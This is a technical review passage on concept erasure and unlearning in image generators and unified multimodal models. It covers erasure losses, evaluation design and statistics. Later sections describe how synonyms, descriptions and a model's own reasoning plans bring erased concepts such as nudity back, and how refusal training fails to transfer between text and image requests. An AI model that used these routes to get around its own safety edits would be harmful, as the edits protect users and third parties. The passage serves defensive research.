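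GEM uses a surrogate prompt ĉ and measures two distances. One is from the student's velocity to the teacher's velocity under the surrogate, and the other is to the teacher's velocity under the unwanted prompt:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c)-v^*(x_t,\hat c)\rVert,\qquad d_{\text{unsafe}}=\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c)-v^*(x_t,c)\rVert,$$

$$L_{\text{GEM}}=\max\big(0,\;d_{\text{safe}}-\eta\,d_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

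At the start, the student matches the unsafe velocity, so d_unsafe is zero and the loss equals the distance to the safe velocity. If the unsafe velocity is at 0 on a line and the safe velocity is at 1, then with η = 1, the setting for nudity, the loss falls from 1 when the student is at 0 to zero when it reaches 0.5. The loss then stops moving the student toward the safe velocity, though the student may still be only halfway to a safe picture.

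GEM also trains on several consecutive steps of the same generation, as Obliviate trains on a full sequence of tokens. It takes the first ten steps for nudity and the first five for people and cartoon characters. The idea came from an earlier method, EraseFlow, which raises the probability that the model follows the whole path to a safe picture when given an unsafe prompt. Grebe and colleagues showed that, for flow matching, this amounts almost to matching velocities. If each step of length Δ lands near the point its velocity leads to, with Gaussian noise of variance σ², then the log-probability of one step along the safe path is

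$$-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,c)-v^*(x_t,\hat c)\rVert^2+\text{constant}.$$

Making the safe path more likely therefore means training the student to match the safe velocities along that path. Replacing EraseFlow's objective with this simpler one barely changed the nudity rates on three benchmarks.

GEM has more trouble with gore, as Obliviate does. On FLUX.1-dev the detection rate fell from 84% to 51%. But a later method got much further with the same detector, which suggests that gore is less resistant to erasure than these figures imply. Leghettas and Püschel (2026), in *BEM*, kept most of GEM's procedure and replaced its loss. Let u_c be the teacher's velocity under the unwanted prompt and u_a its velocity under the surrogate. The student's target lies on the line through both, at or beyond the safe end:

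$$\bar u=u_a+s\,(u_a-u_c),\qquad s\ge 0.$$

A squared error would charge the student equally for missing this target in any direction. But only errors along the line from u_c to u_a bear on whether the concept appears. Errors across it change the picture in other ways. BEM therefore learns a separate price for each kind. In simplified form, if the student's error has a component e₁ along the line and e₂ across it, the loss is

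$$L_{\text{BEM}}\approx\tfrac12\big(p\,e_1^2+q\,e_2^2\big),$$

and the method learns p and q. With p = 4 and q = 1, for example, an error along the line costs four times as much as an equal error across it. The full version adds a small neural network that lets these costs vary with the velocity itself, but keeps the loss within a family called Bregman divergences, which are exactly the losses that keep flow-matching training valid. To choose among them, the training alternates between two tasks. It takes a step of erasure with the current prices, scores the resulting model on how far it has moved toward the surrogate and how well it has kept its predictions for the surrogate prompt, and adjusts the prices to improve that score.

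Leghettas and Püschel reran GEM themselves, so the rates below come from the same prompts and detectors.

| Measure on FLUX.1-dev | Original | GEM | BEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 66.67% | 27.72% | 10.53% |
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 52.04% | 22.11% | 26.02% |
| Gore, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 84.27% | 53.85% | 14.36% |
| Albert Einstein, after erasing him | 99% | 10% | 0% |
| Three other public figures, after erasing Einstein | 98.67% | 93.33% | 72.67% |
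| Training time for nudity | none | 4 minutes | 3.5 hours |

BEM removed far more gore, but the comparison combines two changes, the learned prices and a target that doesn't stop at the halfway point, so the table doesn't show how much the learning contributed. BEM also did worse on one of the nudity tests. When it erased Einstein completely, it also made the model much worse at generating Nelson Mandela. A classifier recognized Mandela in 21% of the images that should have shown him, compared with 81% after GEM. Leghettas and Püschel suggest that the erasure also removed facial features the two men share. The retention score couldn't reflect this loss because it was measured only on the surrogate prompt.

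Neither method has been tested on a unified model. Grebe et al. and Leghettas and Püschel both used FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which only generate images. A developer could apply either loss to BAGEL by training an adapter in the generation expert alone. But GEM's adapters change the queries and keys in attention, and such an adapter would leave the prompt's keys frozen in BAGEL, so the erasure rates from FLUX.1-dev may not carry over.

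## Testing both generation and recognition

Neither EAR nor Obliviate trains on photographs, and their published tests hardly use any. *EAR* aims to stop the model from generating the concept for related prompts while preserving its ability to generate everything else, and it reports no recognition score. For Liquid and Emu3-Gen, Shakibania and colleagues scored only generated images. Emu3-Gen is a specialized generator, so a recognition score for it would have meant little. They tested recognition only in the experiment that merged adapters for up to five object classes into Janus-Pro, where they reported scores on POPE, which tests object recognition, and GenEval, which tests how well generated images follow prompts.

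### What a flat POPE score can show

POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" According to *RePOPE* (2025), a paper on errors in POPE's labels, the usual version uses 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE uses three ways of choosing the absent objects, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions.

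The merged adapters made Janus-Pro worse at following prompts in general but hardly changed its general vision. Its POPE score fell from 87.83 to about 87.5 after erasure, a difference of roughly ten answers per 3,000 questions. Its GenEval score fell further, from 79.38 to about 74–75. *UniMore* (2026) describes GenEval as having 553 prompts with four images each, so if every image counted equally, a five-point drop would mean about 110 more failures among 2,212 images.

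However, POPE's questions cover only the 80 object classes labeled in COCO. These include dogs, chairs and trucks, but not tench, French horns, parachutes or garbage trucks, which are among the classes that Shakibania and colleagues erased. The flat score therefore doesn't show whether Janus-Pro can still recognize the erased concepts. The model could have lost all ability to recognize a tench without getting any more POPE questions wrong.

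POPE does detect broad damage. Guessing gets half of its questions right, so Colasurdo and colleagues convert an accuracy a into 2a − 1, which is zero for a model that guesses. On this measure, Janus-Pro fell only from 75.7 to 75.0 in the erasure experiment, but it fell from 73.6 to 63.8 during the image run in the chain of fine-tuning runs that damaged its recognition.

No published study appears to have measured both generation and recognition of the same erased concept in a unified model. The closest is *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026), which tests edits to facts about 2,971 subjects. The edited models gave the new fact in text up to about 92% of the time, but the best overall accuracy in generated images was 18.5%. These edits replaced facts instead of erasing concepts, and the study compared image generation with text answers, not with recognition of photographs.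 Still, success in text was a poor guide to success in images. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) similarly warns that text-only tests may substantially overestimate how much a vision-language model has forgotten.

### Setting a baseline

Unlearning researchers often compare an edited model with one retrained without the unwanted data. Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues (2026) include this comparison in their formal definition of unlearning in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*. It is the wrong standard for Coca-Cola, because a model that had never seen the can couldn't draw or recognize it. For recognition, the right reference is the original model, tested on the same photographs.

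Erasure can preserve recognition of a concept only if the original model recognizes it, which isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues tested how well models read text in images before any further training. BAGEL scored 86%, Janus-Pro 49% and Chameleon under 20%. A logo is mostly lettering, so Chameleon might fail to name the brand in many photographs even before erasure.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, made this requirement a formal check and added checks that the scoring and training code work as intended. They also found that the benchmark MMBench contains 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split put about half of the questions to be forgotten into the retained set as well. Product photographs carry the same risk, since many websites reuse one press photograph with different crops. A developer should remove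 near-duplicates before dividing photographs between training and testing.

### Photographs, questions and prompts

For the logo, the test set should contain real photographs of Coca-Cola cans, bottles, signs and trucks, none of which appeared in training. It should also include similar subjects, such as Pepsi cans, plain red cans and other brands with white script, as well as ordinary scenes without drinks.

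The controls without Coca-Cola show whether a model answers yes to everything. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced POPE, reports an extreme case in which MultiModal-GPT answered yes to 99.97% of the questions in one set. It therefore answered correctly about every object that was present, but its overall accuracy was 50.03%.

Near neighbors matter because erasure tends to spread to similar concepts. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured this in Stable Diffusion. A model with "cat" erased, for example, should also stop drawing kittens but still draw tigers. The table shows how often CLIP identified the requested concept in the images, averaged over ten erased objects.

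| Method | Erased concept | Synonyms | Similar concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

Receler removed the most, but scores for similar concepts also fell by almost 20 points. UCE left those concepts nearly intact but removed much less. These figures cover generation. A unified model could also get worse at telling similar concepts apart when it recognizes images, for instance if it began to call every red can a Pepsi.

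The developer should ask about each photograph in several ways, with a new conversation for each question so that one question can't give away the answer to another:

1. "Describe this picture." A caption shows whether the model mentions the brand unprompted.
2. "What brand is this?" The model has to produce the name itself.
3. "Is this Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Dr Pepper or none of these?" The model only has to choose.
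4. "Is there a Coca-Cola logo in this picture?" This gives the simplest score, provided that the controls are included.

Text-only questions, such as what the logo looks like, test the model's text knowledge. All of these tests should run through the software that users will have, because testing the weights alone would miss mistakes with a switchable adapter or stored image tokens. For BAGEL, some questions should come after the model has generated an image in the same conversation, because the guarantee for plain questions no longer holds at that point.

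To test generation, the developer needs prompts that name the concept and prompts that only describe it. The Coca-Cola test for Obliviate appears to lack the second kind. Its 56 original prompts all contain the brand name, and so do the ten published examples of the 500 prompts that Shakibania and colleagues added. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of five erasure methods, reports that erased concepts often reappear when prompts describe them implicitly.

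The wording used in training also mattered. When Shakibania and colleagues erased the concept using the phrase "Coca-Cola logo", the logo still appeared in 5.2% of Liquid's test images and 4.1% of Emu3-Gen's. When they instead used a long description of the white script on a red background, which included the brand name, the logo appeared in 54.5% and 91.2%. Erasure under one wording may therefore not carry over to another.

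The generated images also need a quality check, because an image with nothing recognizable in it would pass a test for whether a concept such as a logo had been erased. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the SAeUron method erased the target concepts from 100% of images, but the mean CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07.

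### Three faults in unlearning tests

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu et al., 2026) identifies three faults in tests of multimodal unlearning and introduces GEMMU, a benchmark designed to avoid them. GEMMU covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The paper tested models that answer questions about images but don't generate them, so not every fault applies equally to models that do both.

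One fault is testing on the training examples. The GEMMU paper reviewed eight earlier benchmarks and found that none fully separated training examples from test examples. GEMMU trains on five examples of each concept and tests on ten others. The difference between training and test results was much larger with photographs than with text, because the same landmark can appear from many angles and against many backgrounds. A developer who adds a recognition term to the erasure loss and then measures recognition on the same photographs would be making this mistake.

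Another fault is testing erasure on knowledge that researchers have only just added by fine-tuning, as six of the eight benchmarks do. Under identical settings, such knowledge collapsed during the first pass through the training data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. EAR and Obliviate avoid this fault because Janus-Pro had already learned about churches and Coca-Cola when the researchers received it. But the difference is a reason not to rely too heavily on experiments with invented people, such as the synthetic portraits discussed earlier.

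Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that removing pretrained knowledge must damage other knowledge. Suppose a model's score on the target has to fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit can lower it by at most K. The weights must then move a distance of at least d = γ/K. If any movement of size d costs the retained knowledge at least (μ/2)d² − ε₀d, where ε₀ limits how much a small change could improve that knowledge and μ measures how quickly larger changes harm it, the damage is at least

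$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}.$$

This is positive when ε₀ is small enough. The result assumes that movement in every direction does harm, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The assumption is false for plain recognition in BAGEL, because changes to the generation expert don't affect recognition. For Liquid's backbone, nobody has measured how much damage to recognition is unavoidable.

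The last fault is comparing methods under the same training settings, as five of the eight benchmarks do. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the method RMU clearly beat KL Min, which seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. EAR may likewise have needed different settings when it was compared with Obliviate on Coca-Cola. A developer choosing between methods should tune each one separately, on prompts and photographs that aren't in the final test.

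With these faults corrected, Chew and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on two models. The table shows accuracy for three of the methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. RMU pushes the model's internal activations for the target toward a random vector. GADiff raises the error on the target while training the model to keep other knowledge. IDK trains the model to say it doesn't know.

| Method | Target in photographs, multiple choice | Target in photographs, fill in the name | Target in text, multiple choice | Other concepts in photographs, multiple choice |
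|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 82.6% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| RMU | 2.5% | 1.7% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| GADiff | 13.9% | 0.1% | 31.1% | 56.7% |
| IDK | 65.2% | 7.8% | 86.4% | 53.8% |

After RMU, the model still had its text knowledge but no longer connected it to photographs. After GADiff, it lost much of its text knowledge and its ability to recognize photographs, along with many concepts it should have kept. These methods aim to remove recognition, so low numbers in the target columns count as success. A method for erasing generation should instead leave every number close to its original value. If recognition dropped while text knowledge survived, as with RMU, a developer would know that the edit had damaged the connection between the can's appearance and its name.

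### Lost recognition or a suppressed answer

After IDK, the model could fill in the right name for only 8% of the photographs but still chose it from a list for 65%. The training had mainly suppressed the answer and left much of the recognition intact. An erased unified model might likewise stop naming Coca-Cola but still recognize it, particularly if the developer also trained it to refuse requests for the logo. RMU's multiple-choice accuracy of 2.5% is suspiciously low, because a model that had lost the concept would sometimes guess correctly. The score suggests that the model was either avoiding the correct option or giving answers the scorer couldn't read.

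A probe can help to distinguish these cases by bypassing the model's answer. As a transformer processes a photograph and a question, each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The probe is a small classifier that tries to determine from one of these vectors whether the photograph shows Coca-Cola. If h(x) is the hidden state for photograph x, the usual linear probe computes

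$$P(\text{Coca-Cola}\mid x)=\sigma\big(w\cdot h(x)+b\big),$$

where σ converts the result into a probability, and w and b are the only weights that training changes. The test works as follows:

1. Give the original model several hundred photographs, half of Coca-Cola and half of near neighbors, with the same neutral question each time. Save the hidden state just before the answer begins, at several layers.
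2. Train a probe for each layer and test it on photographs it hasn't seen.
3. Do the same with the edited model, and train new probes, since the edit may have changed how the hidden states represent the brand.

If the edited model fails to name the can but probes still work on its last layers, the information is present and something is suppressing the answer. If the probes work in early layers and fail in later ones, the model loses the information between them. If the probes fail in every layer, the information is gone or has taken a form that a linear probe can't detect.

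The choice of layer matters in Janus-Pro because the recognition encoder is frozen during erasure. A probe on the encoder's output would give the same result before and after, whatever happened to the language model. The choice of photographs also matters, because a probe trained on photographs of Coca-Cola cans and empty kitchens could succeed just by detecting red. The developer can also train a probe on randomly shuffled labels. This probe should do no better than guessing on new photographs.

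Tests of a model's answers and tests of its hidden states can give different results. Khan and colleagues compared 170 unlearned models that still performed well with reference models trained without the forgotten data. In accuracy, 78% had moved closer to the reference, but in hidden states, 94% had moved farther away. In a version of the experiment that shuffled the multiple-choice options during training, they also changed the order of the options during testing. The unlearned models answered 25% of the supposedly forgotten ScienceQA questions, while the reference answered 6%.

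Developers should therefore use the probe to explain a failure, not to decide whether the model passes. If a blind user asks what is on the table, a Coca-Cola signal in layer 25 doesn't help them unless the model mentions the brand. When the concept is a private person's face, the developer wants the model to stop recognizing it, so a probe that can still identify the person is a warning that the model retains information about their identity.

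### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has erased Coca-Cola from a unified model and, before looking at any results, has set two rules:

- The concept detection rate must be below 5%, even at the top of its 95% confidence interval.
- Recognition must not have fallen by more than 5 percentage points, even at the top of the interval for the loss. This applies separately to photographs with Coca-Cola and to those without it.

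The developer generates 500 images, and a detector finds the logo in 12, or 2.4%. A standard formula for the 95% interval of a proportion p from n images, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With p = 0.024 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.1%, so the model passes the generation rule. The formula assumes the images are independent. If the developer made ten images from each of 50 prompts, and most of the logos came from two of those prompts, the true uncertainty would be larger. A small test would also leave a lot of uncertainty, since zero detections in 95 images would still be compatible with a rate of up to 3.9%.

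For recognition, the original and edited models answer the same question about the same 400 photographs:

| Photographs | Both models right | Only the original right | Only the edited model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with Coca-Cola | 180 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 200 without it | 180 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| All 400 | 360 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Overall, accuracy fell from 376 to 368 correct answers, or from 94% to 92%. Only the photographs on which the models differ contribute to this change. If the original alone was right on b photographs and the edited model alone on c, the loss and its approximate 95% interval are

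$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

For all 400 photographs, this gives a loss of 2 points, with an interval from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 4.4, so the model would pass a 5-point limit. Without the pairing, the interval would extend to a loss of 5.5 points and the model would fail, which is a good reason to record the answer for every photograph and not just the totals.

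But the rule treats the two groups separately. On the Coca-Cola photographs, accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, a loss of 5 points with an interval from 1.4 to 8.6. On the others, it rose by 1 point. The edited model answers no slightly more often when asked about Coca-Cola, so it misses more of the Coca-Cola photographs and gets a few more of the others right. It therefore fails the recognition rule, but a developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could easily have used the combined figure and reported a pass.

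### Errors in the detector

The result for generation also depends on the detector that found those 12 logos. Suppose it finds a share s of real logos and wrongly reports one in a share f of clean images. If r is the detection rate it reports, the true rate is

$$t=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

If the detector catches 90% of logos (s = 90%) and wrongly flags 2% of images without one (f = 2%), a reported rate of 2.4% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.5%, so most of the detections would be false alarms. With f = 0.5%, the true rate is about 2.1%. When a logo is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can change the conclusion. A developer should estimate s and f by checking images from the edited model by hand, since erasure may leave half-formed logos that rarely appear in other images.

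Checking the 12 flagged images takes a few minutes. Confirming that the other 488 contain no logo is harder. Even if a person looks at 200 of them and finds none, the detector could still have missed a logo in up to 1.9% of the unflagged images, or about nine, which is nearly as many as the 12 it flagged.

After erasure, the vision-language models that Shakibania and colleagues used as judges for Coca-Cola disagreed more about Liquid's images than about Janus-Pro's. These are the shares of Liquid's images in which each found the logo:

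| Judge | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.0% | 12.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 94.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.5% | 0.9% |
| Majority of the three | 94.6% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% | 2.5% |

Every judge again found a large drop. A majority vote helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If LLaVA and Phi had reported logos independently, they would both have reported one in only about 1.7% of the erased model's images. Qwen found a logo in under 1%, so LLaVA and Phi must both have reported one in more than 4%. They may have found the same real logos or made the same mistakes, and a person would have to look at the images to tell which.

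Scoring recognition is difficult because captions and free answers vary. "Coke" should count as correct, while "a red soda can" is accurate but doesn't show that the model recognizes the brand. Khan and colleagues found that a lenient scorer hid most of the difference between models that had learned the test material and models that hadn't. Fixing a list of accepted names before the test avoids much of this problem.

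The erased model should never be used to check its own images for the erased concept, although this is convenient because unified models can answer questions about images. If erasure had destroyed the model's ability to recognize Coca-Cola, it would detect no logos even if its images contained them, and the measured detection rate would be zero.

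## How language knowledge brings an erased concept back

Erasure changes what a model draws for the prompts used in erasure training and, if it works well, for similar prompts. It may not change the model's language knowledge of the concept. After a developer erases "Coca-Cola logo", the backbone may still encode other names for the drink, the look of the can, the company's history and what people associate with it. A prompt that draws on any of these can fall outside what the training covered, and the model may produce the logo in response.

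Rewording a prompt can also bring back an erased concept in Stable Diffusion, but a person has to think of the new wording. A unified model contains a language model that can supply it even when no one is trying to get around the erasure. Safety researchers have begun to treat this link between understanding and generation as a separate weakness.

### Synonyms and descriptions

The simplest way to bring back an erased concept is to use another word for it. "Naked" still worked after *EAR* erased "nudity", and refusal training mostly didn't affect the coded expression for feet in *Modal Aphasia*. Whether training on one word also affects another depends on how much the model's processing of the two overlaps. Developers can find this out only by testing.

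*EMMA* measures how erasure weakens as the wording moves away from the concept's name. The benchmark covers 206 concepts, with prompts that use the name, synonyms, or short and long descriptions that avoid the name. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion, eager for a walk, with a wagging tail. ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions, and a human evaluation checked that people understood them as intended. The table shows how often a detector still found the object in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over 79 kinds of everyday object. ESD, UCE and MACE all remap the unwanted concept to something else.

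| Model | Name | Synonyms | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

MACE seems to erase an object almost perfectly when the prompt names it, but the object comes back in nearly a third of images when the prompt is a long description. That rate understates the recovery, because the original model also sometimes fails to draw the right object from a description. After MACE, the model keeps 1.5% of its original ability to draw an object from its name and 38% of its ability to draw one from a long description. After ESD, it keeps 11% and 50%.

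For 30 brand logos, MACE left about two thirds of the model's ability to draw a logo from a short description, but only about a quarter of its ability to draw one from the brand's name. A detector found the logo in 13.1% of images generated from short descriptions after MACE, down from 20.0% with the original model. At such low rates, some of the remaining detections may be false alarms.

For celebrities, the original model drew the right person from a short description only 4% of the time, so a low rate after erasure isn't evidence that the erasure worked. Unified models may be much better than Stable Diffusion at working out whom a description refers to. *EMMA* tested only versions of Stable Diffusion, so its results can't be used to predict how Liquid or Janus-Pro would behave, and its celebrity results in particular could lead readers to overestimate how well erasure would work in those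 models.

### Reasoning before drawing

BAGEL can write the description itself. In its thinking mode, the understanding expert first describes what the picture should contain, and the generation expert then produces the picture from both the prompt and this description.

This is how BAGEL got from the country that invented sushi to cherry blossoms. In *UniReason 1.0*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to do more of this, using examples that required knowledge of culture, science, space, time or logic that the prompt left out. In the cultural examples, the model had to work out which person, event or custom an indirect prompt meant and then describe what it looks like. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning, and Qwen-Image generated the pictures. The first stage of training updated only BAGEL's generation expert, and the second updated all of its weights.

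They tested the result, UniReason, on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that depend on outside knowledge.

| Model and procedure | WISE score |
|---|---|
| BAGEL, drawing directly | 0.52 |
| BAGEL, with written reasoning | 0.70 |
| UniReason, drawing directly | 0.58 |
| UniReason, with written reasoning | 0.73 |
| UniReason, with reasoning and a correction of the first draft | 0.78 |

UniReason uses the same weights whether it draws directly or writes out its reasoning first, so the rise from 0.58 to 0.73 came from the text. The model already had much of the knowledge it needed, but used it in the picture only after putting it into words. An erased concept could return the same way. But Wang and colleagues didn't test an erased model, so their scores don't show that written reasoning can bypass an edit to the generation expert.

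Whether it can depends on what the model writes. Let r be a plan that the model might write for a request q, and let G(q, r) be the probability that a picture based on both contains the erased concept. The detection rate for the request is then

$$G(q)=\sum_r p(r\mid q)\,G(q,r).$$

If the developer edits only BAGEL's generation expert, the probabilities p(r | q) for a text-only request don't change. Erasure therefore has to lower G(q, r) for every kind of plan the model is likely to write.

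Suppose, with invented numbers, that a request hints at Coca-Cola. The model names the brand in 60% of its plans, describes the can without naming it in 30%, and does neither in 10%. If the erased model draws the logo from 3% of the first kind, 50% of the second and none of the third, the overall rate is

$$0.6\times0.03+0.3\times0.50+0.1\times0=16.8\%.$$

Almost all of this comes from the plans that describe the can. A developer who tested only prompts with the brand name would expect a detection rate of about 3%. To find the difference, they could run the same requests with thinking off and on, save the plans, and calculate separate detection rates for plans that name the concept and plans that describe it.

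UniReason's correction step might also bring back an erased concept. The model examines its first picture, writes down what is missing or wrong, and edits the picture accordingly. Its training examples include corrections for missing objects. If an erased model responds to "a can of Coca-Cola" with a plain red can, the recognition ability that the developer deliberately preserved could help it detect the missing logo and write an editing instruction that describes it. This possibility follows from the design, but the UniReason experiments don't address it.

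### When words make the picture safer

Planning can also help the erasure. When a user only hints at a brand and the plan spells out "Coca-Cola", the plan replaces an unusual wording with the one the erasure covered. In the example above, such plans led to the logo only 3% of the time. Without a plan, the same hint might have produced the logo despite the edit.

A plan can also leave the concept out. The captions that *VCE* used to produce its clean training pictures worked this way.

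Negative prompting gives the model a phrase for what to avoid and steers each visual token away from it, without changing any weights. Shakibania and colleagues used it as a baseline. On the nudity prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt, it reduced the nudity detection rate for Janus-Pro's images from 62.08% to 18.47%, close to Obliviate's 18.11%. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts, the rate was 18.95% with negative prompting and 1.05% with Obliviate.

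So language can suppress a concept as well as supply it. But the model doesn't plan its own picture in either case, so this is only indirect evidence about thinking modes. The effect of planning probably depends on what the developer trained the model to write. UniReason's training rewards plans that fill in whatever the user left unsaid, which could bring back an erased concept if that is the missing detail.

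### How the wording used for erasure affects coverage

If descriptions bring erased concepts back, erasing with a fuller description might prevent this. Shakibania and colleagues tried it with Obliviate. The longer wording weakened the erasure of the Coca-Cola logo but strengthened the erasure of nudity. The table gives concept detection rates, and those for nudity are averages over four sets of test prompts.

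| Concept | Model | Before erasure | Simple phrase | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Liquid | 43.88% | 6.36% | 3.74% |
| Nudity | Emu3-Gen | 39.89% | 27.78% | 4.76% |
| Nudity | Janus-Pro | 37.74% | 8.21% | 6.33% |
| Coca-Cola | Liquid | 94.60% | 5.22% | 54.50% |
| Coca-Cola | Emu3-Gen | 98.74% | 4.14% | 91.19% |
| Coca-Cola | Janus-Pro | 87.77% | 0.18% | 19.60% |

Shakibania and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept. Nudity has no fixed appearance and many related expressions, so a longer phrase covers more of them. A logo is one specific mark with one usual name, so that name identifies it best.

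The fuller logo prompt still included the brand name, so it wasn't an attempt to erase the logo through a description alone. It may have failed because the student learned to avoid the logo after a long sentence about lettering, and this carried over poorly to test prompts that mention the brand in everyday scenes. Short training probably isn't the whole reason, because Emu3-Gen's final settings for nudity and Coca-Cola both used only 30 updates, and the long wording worked well for nudity.

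A longer prompt therefore doesn't necessarily widen coverage, because the added words may move it away from what users type. Covering a brand's name, nicknames and appearance probably requires separate prompts. The experiment used one wording per run, so it doesn't show whether training on several would combine their strengths. It does show that wider coverage can reduce image quality. On Emu3-Gen, FID after nudity erasure was 13.54 with the simple phrase and 15.33 with the fuller one.

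### Does forgetting cross between text and images?

Two 2026 studies of vision-language models seem to disagree about whether forgetting carries over better from text to requests that arrive as images, or the reverse. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found that training on text carried over to images better than training on images carried over to text. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, which introduces the UNLINK-VL benchmark, reports the opposite. All the models in both studies answer in text, so neither study tests image generation.

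| | Balaji and colleagues | *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* |
|---|---|---|
| What to forget | How to help with harmful requests | Facts about 250 real people, places, works and other entities |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, IDEFICS | Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision |
| Images in the test | Pictures of written requests | Photographs and other pictures of the entity |
| Measure | Share of harmful requests that succeed | Accuracy of the answers |
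| Direction that transfers better | Text to images | Images to text |

Balaji and colleagues trained each model to stop complying with harmful requests. After training on text, fewer than 5% of harmful requests in images succeeded on any of the three models. After training on images, the success rate for text requests was 40.3% on LLaVA, 31.9% on IDEFICS and 3.1% on InstructBLIP. In these figures, any reply without a standard refusal phrase counts as a success, even nonsense. When measured with a safety classifier, the rates were 13.9%, 9.7% and 2.8%, but people who checked a sample of replies found that the classifier missed about half of the unsafe ones.

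UNLINK-VL asks the same factual question in two forms. One names the entity, as in "What is Taylor Swift's place of birth?", and the other shows a picture and asks about the person in it. With the method that made Qwen3-VL-8B forget most, accuracy changed as follows:

| Training | Questions with the name | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
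| Text and pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Training on text lowered accuracy by 41.5% on questions that named the concept but by only 14.0% on questions that used a picture, a gap of about 27 percentage points. The gap was about 19 points after training with pictures. The gaps averaged 21.2 points for text and 12.2 points for pictures across four methods, each run with full fine-tuning and with LoRA.

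Most of the disagreement probably comes from the test images, which require reading in one study and visual recognition in the other. In Balaji and colleagues' test, the image contains the written request, so the model reads much the same words it learned to refuse. In UNLINK-VL, the name appears nowhere in the question, so the model has to recall the fact from a face or a building. Text training may have weakened only its ability to recall the fact from the name.

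Whether the model is trained to refuse or to forget facts seems to matter less. One of the UNLINK-VL methods trains the model to answer "I don't know", which is close to a refusal, and it shows the same asymmetry as the others. Under full fine-tuning, the gap was about 26 points after text training and 16 after training with pictures.

In the study by Balaji and colleagues, how far forgetting crossed between images and text depended on fusion, the way a model connects images to its language model. InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 vectors before the language model processes it, and forgetting crossed almost completely in both directions. LLaVA projects image features into the language model's input, and much more harmful content remained available through text. But no model appears in both studies, so the reversal could be due to fusion, the task, or both. The UNLINK-VL comparison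 of the two directions is also better controlled, because its questions cover the same facts each way. Balaji and colleagues used 500 images for one direction and 72 text requests for the other, and the text requests varied much more in how direct they were.

Even the stronger direction was fragile. When Balaji and colleagues used a more varied set of images containing written requests, between 58% and 69% of replies from the text-trained models lacked a refusal. The safety classifier flagged 16% to 39% as unsafe. Forgetting seems to depend on the form of the request, and a small change in form can weaken it.

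For a unified model, the closest equivalent to the UNLINK-VL result would be an erasure that works when the prompt names Coca-Cola but fails when the user uploads a photograph of the can and asks for an image of it on a billboard. The generation test should therefore include both prompts that name the concept and photographs of it.

### Covering more prompts can damage similar concepts

A developer who wants to block these routes can train on a broader set of prompts that covers the concept's names, nicknames, descriptions, parts and typical settings. *EAR* partly does this by using six language models to generate varied prompts. The main drawback is that the model handles harmless requests less well when they resemble the erased concept. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that this harm is partly unavoidable because related concepts occupy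 overlapping regions inside the model.

They ran prompts for each concept through Stable Diffusion and recorded the average activation at one cross-attention layer, which is a vector of numbers. The activations for "horse" form a region in this space, and so do those for "donkey". If R_u is the region of the unwanted concept, slightly widened, and the other regions are R_c, the overlap is

$$\kappa=\frac{\operatorname{vol}\big(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\big)}{\operatorname{vol}(R_u)}.$$

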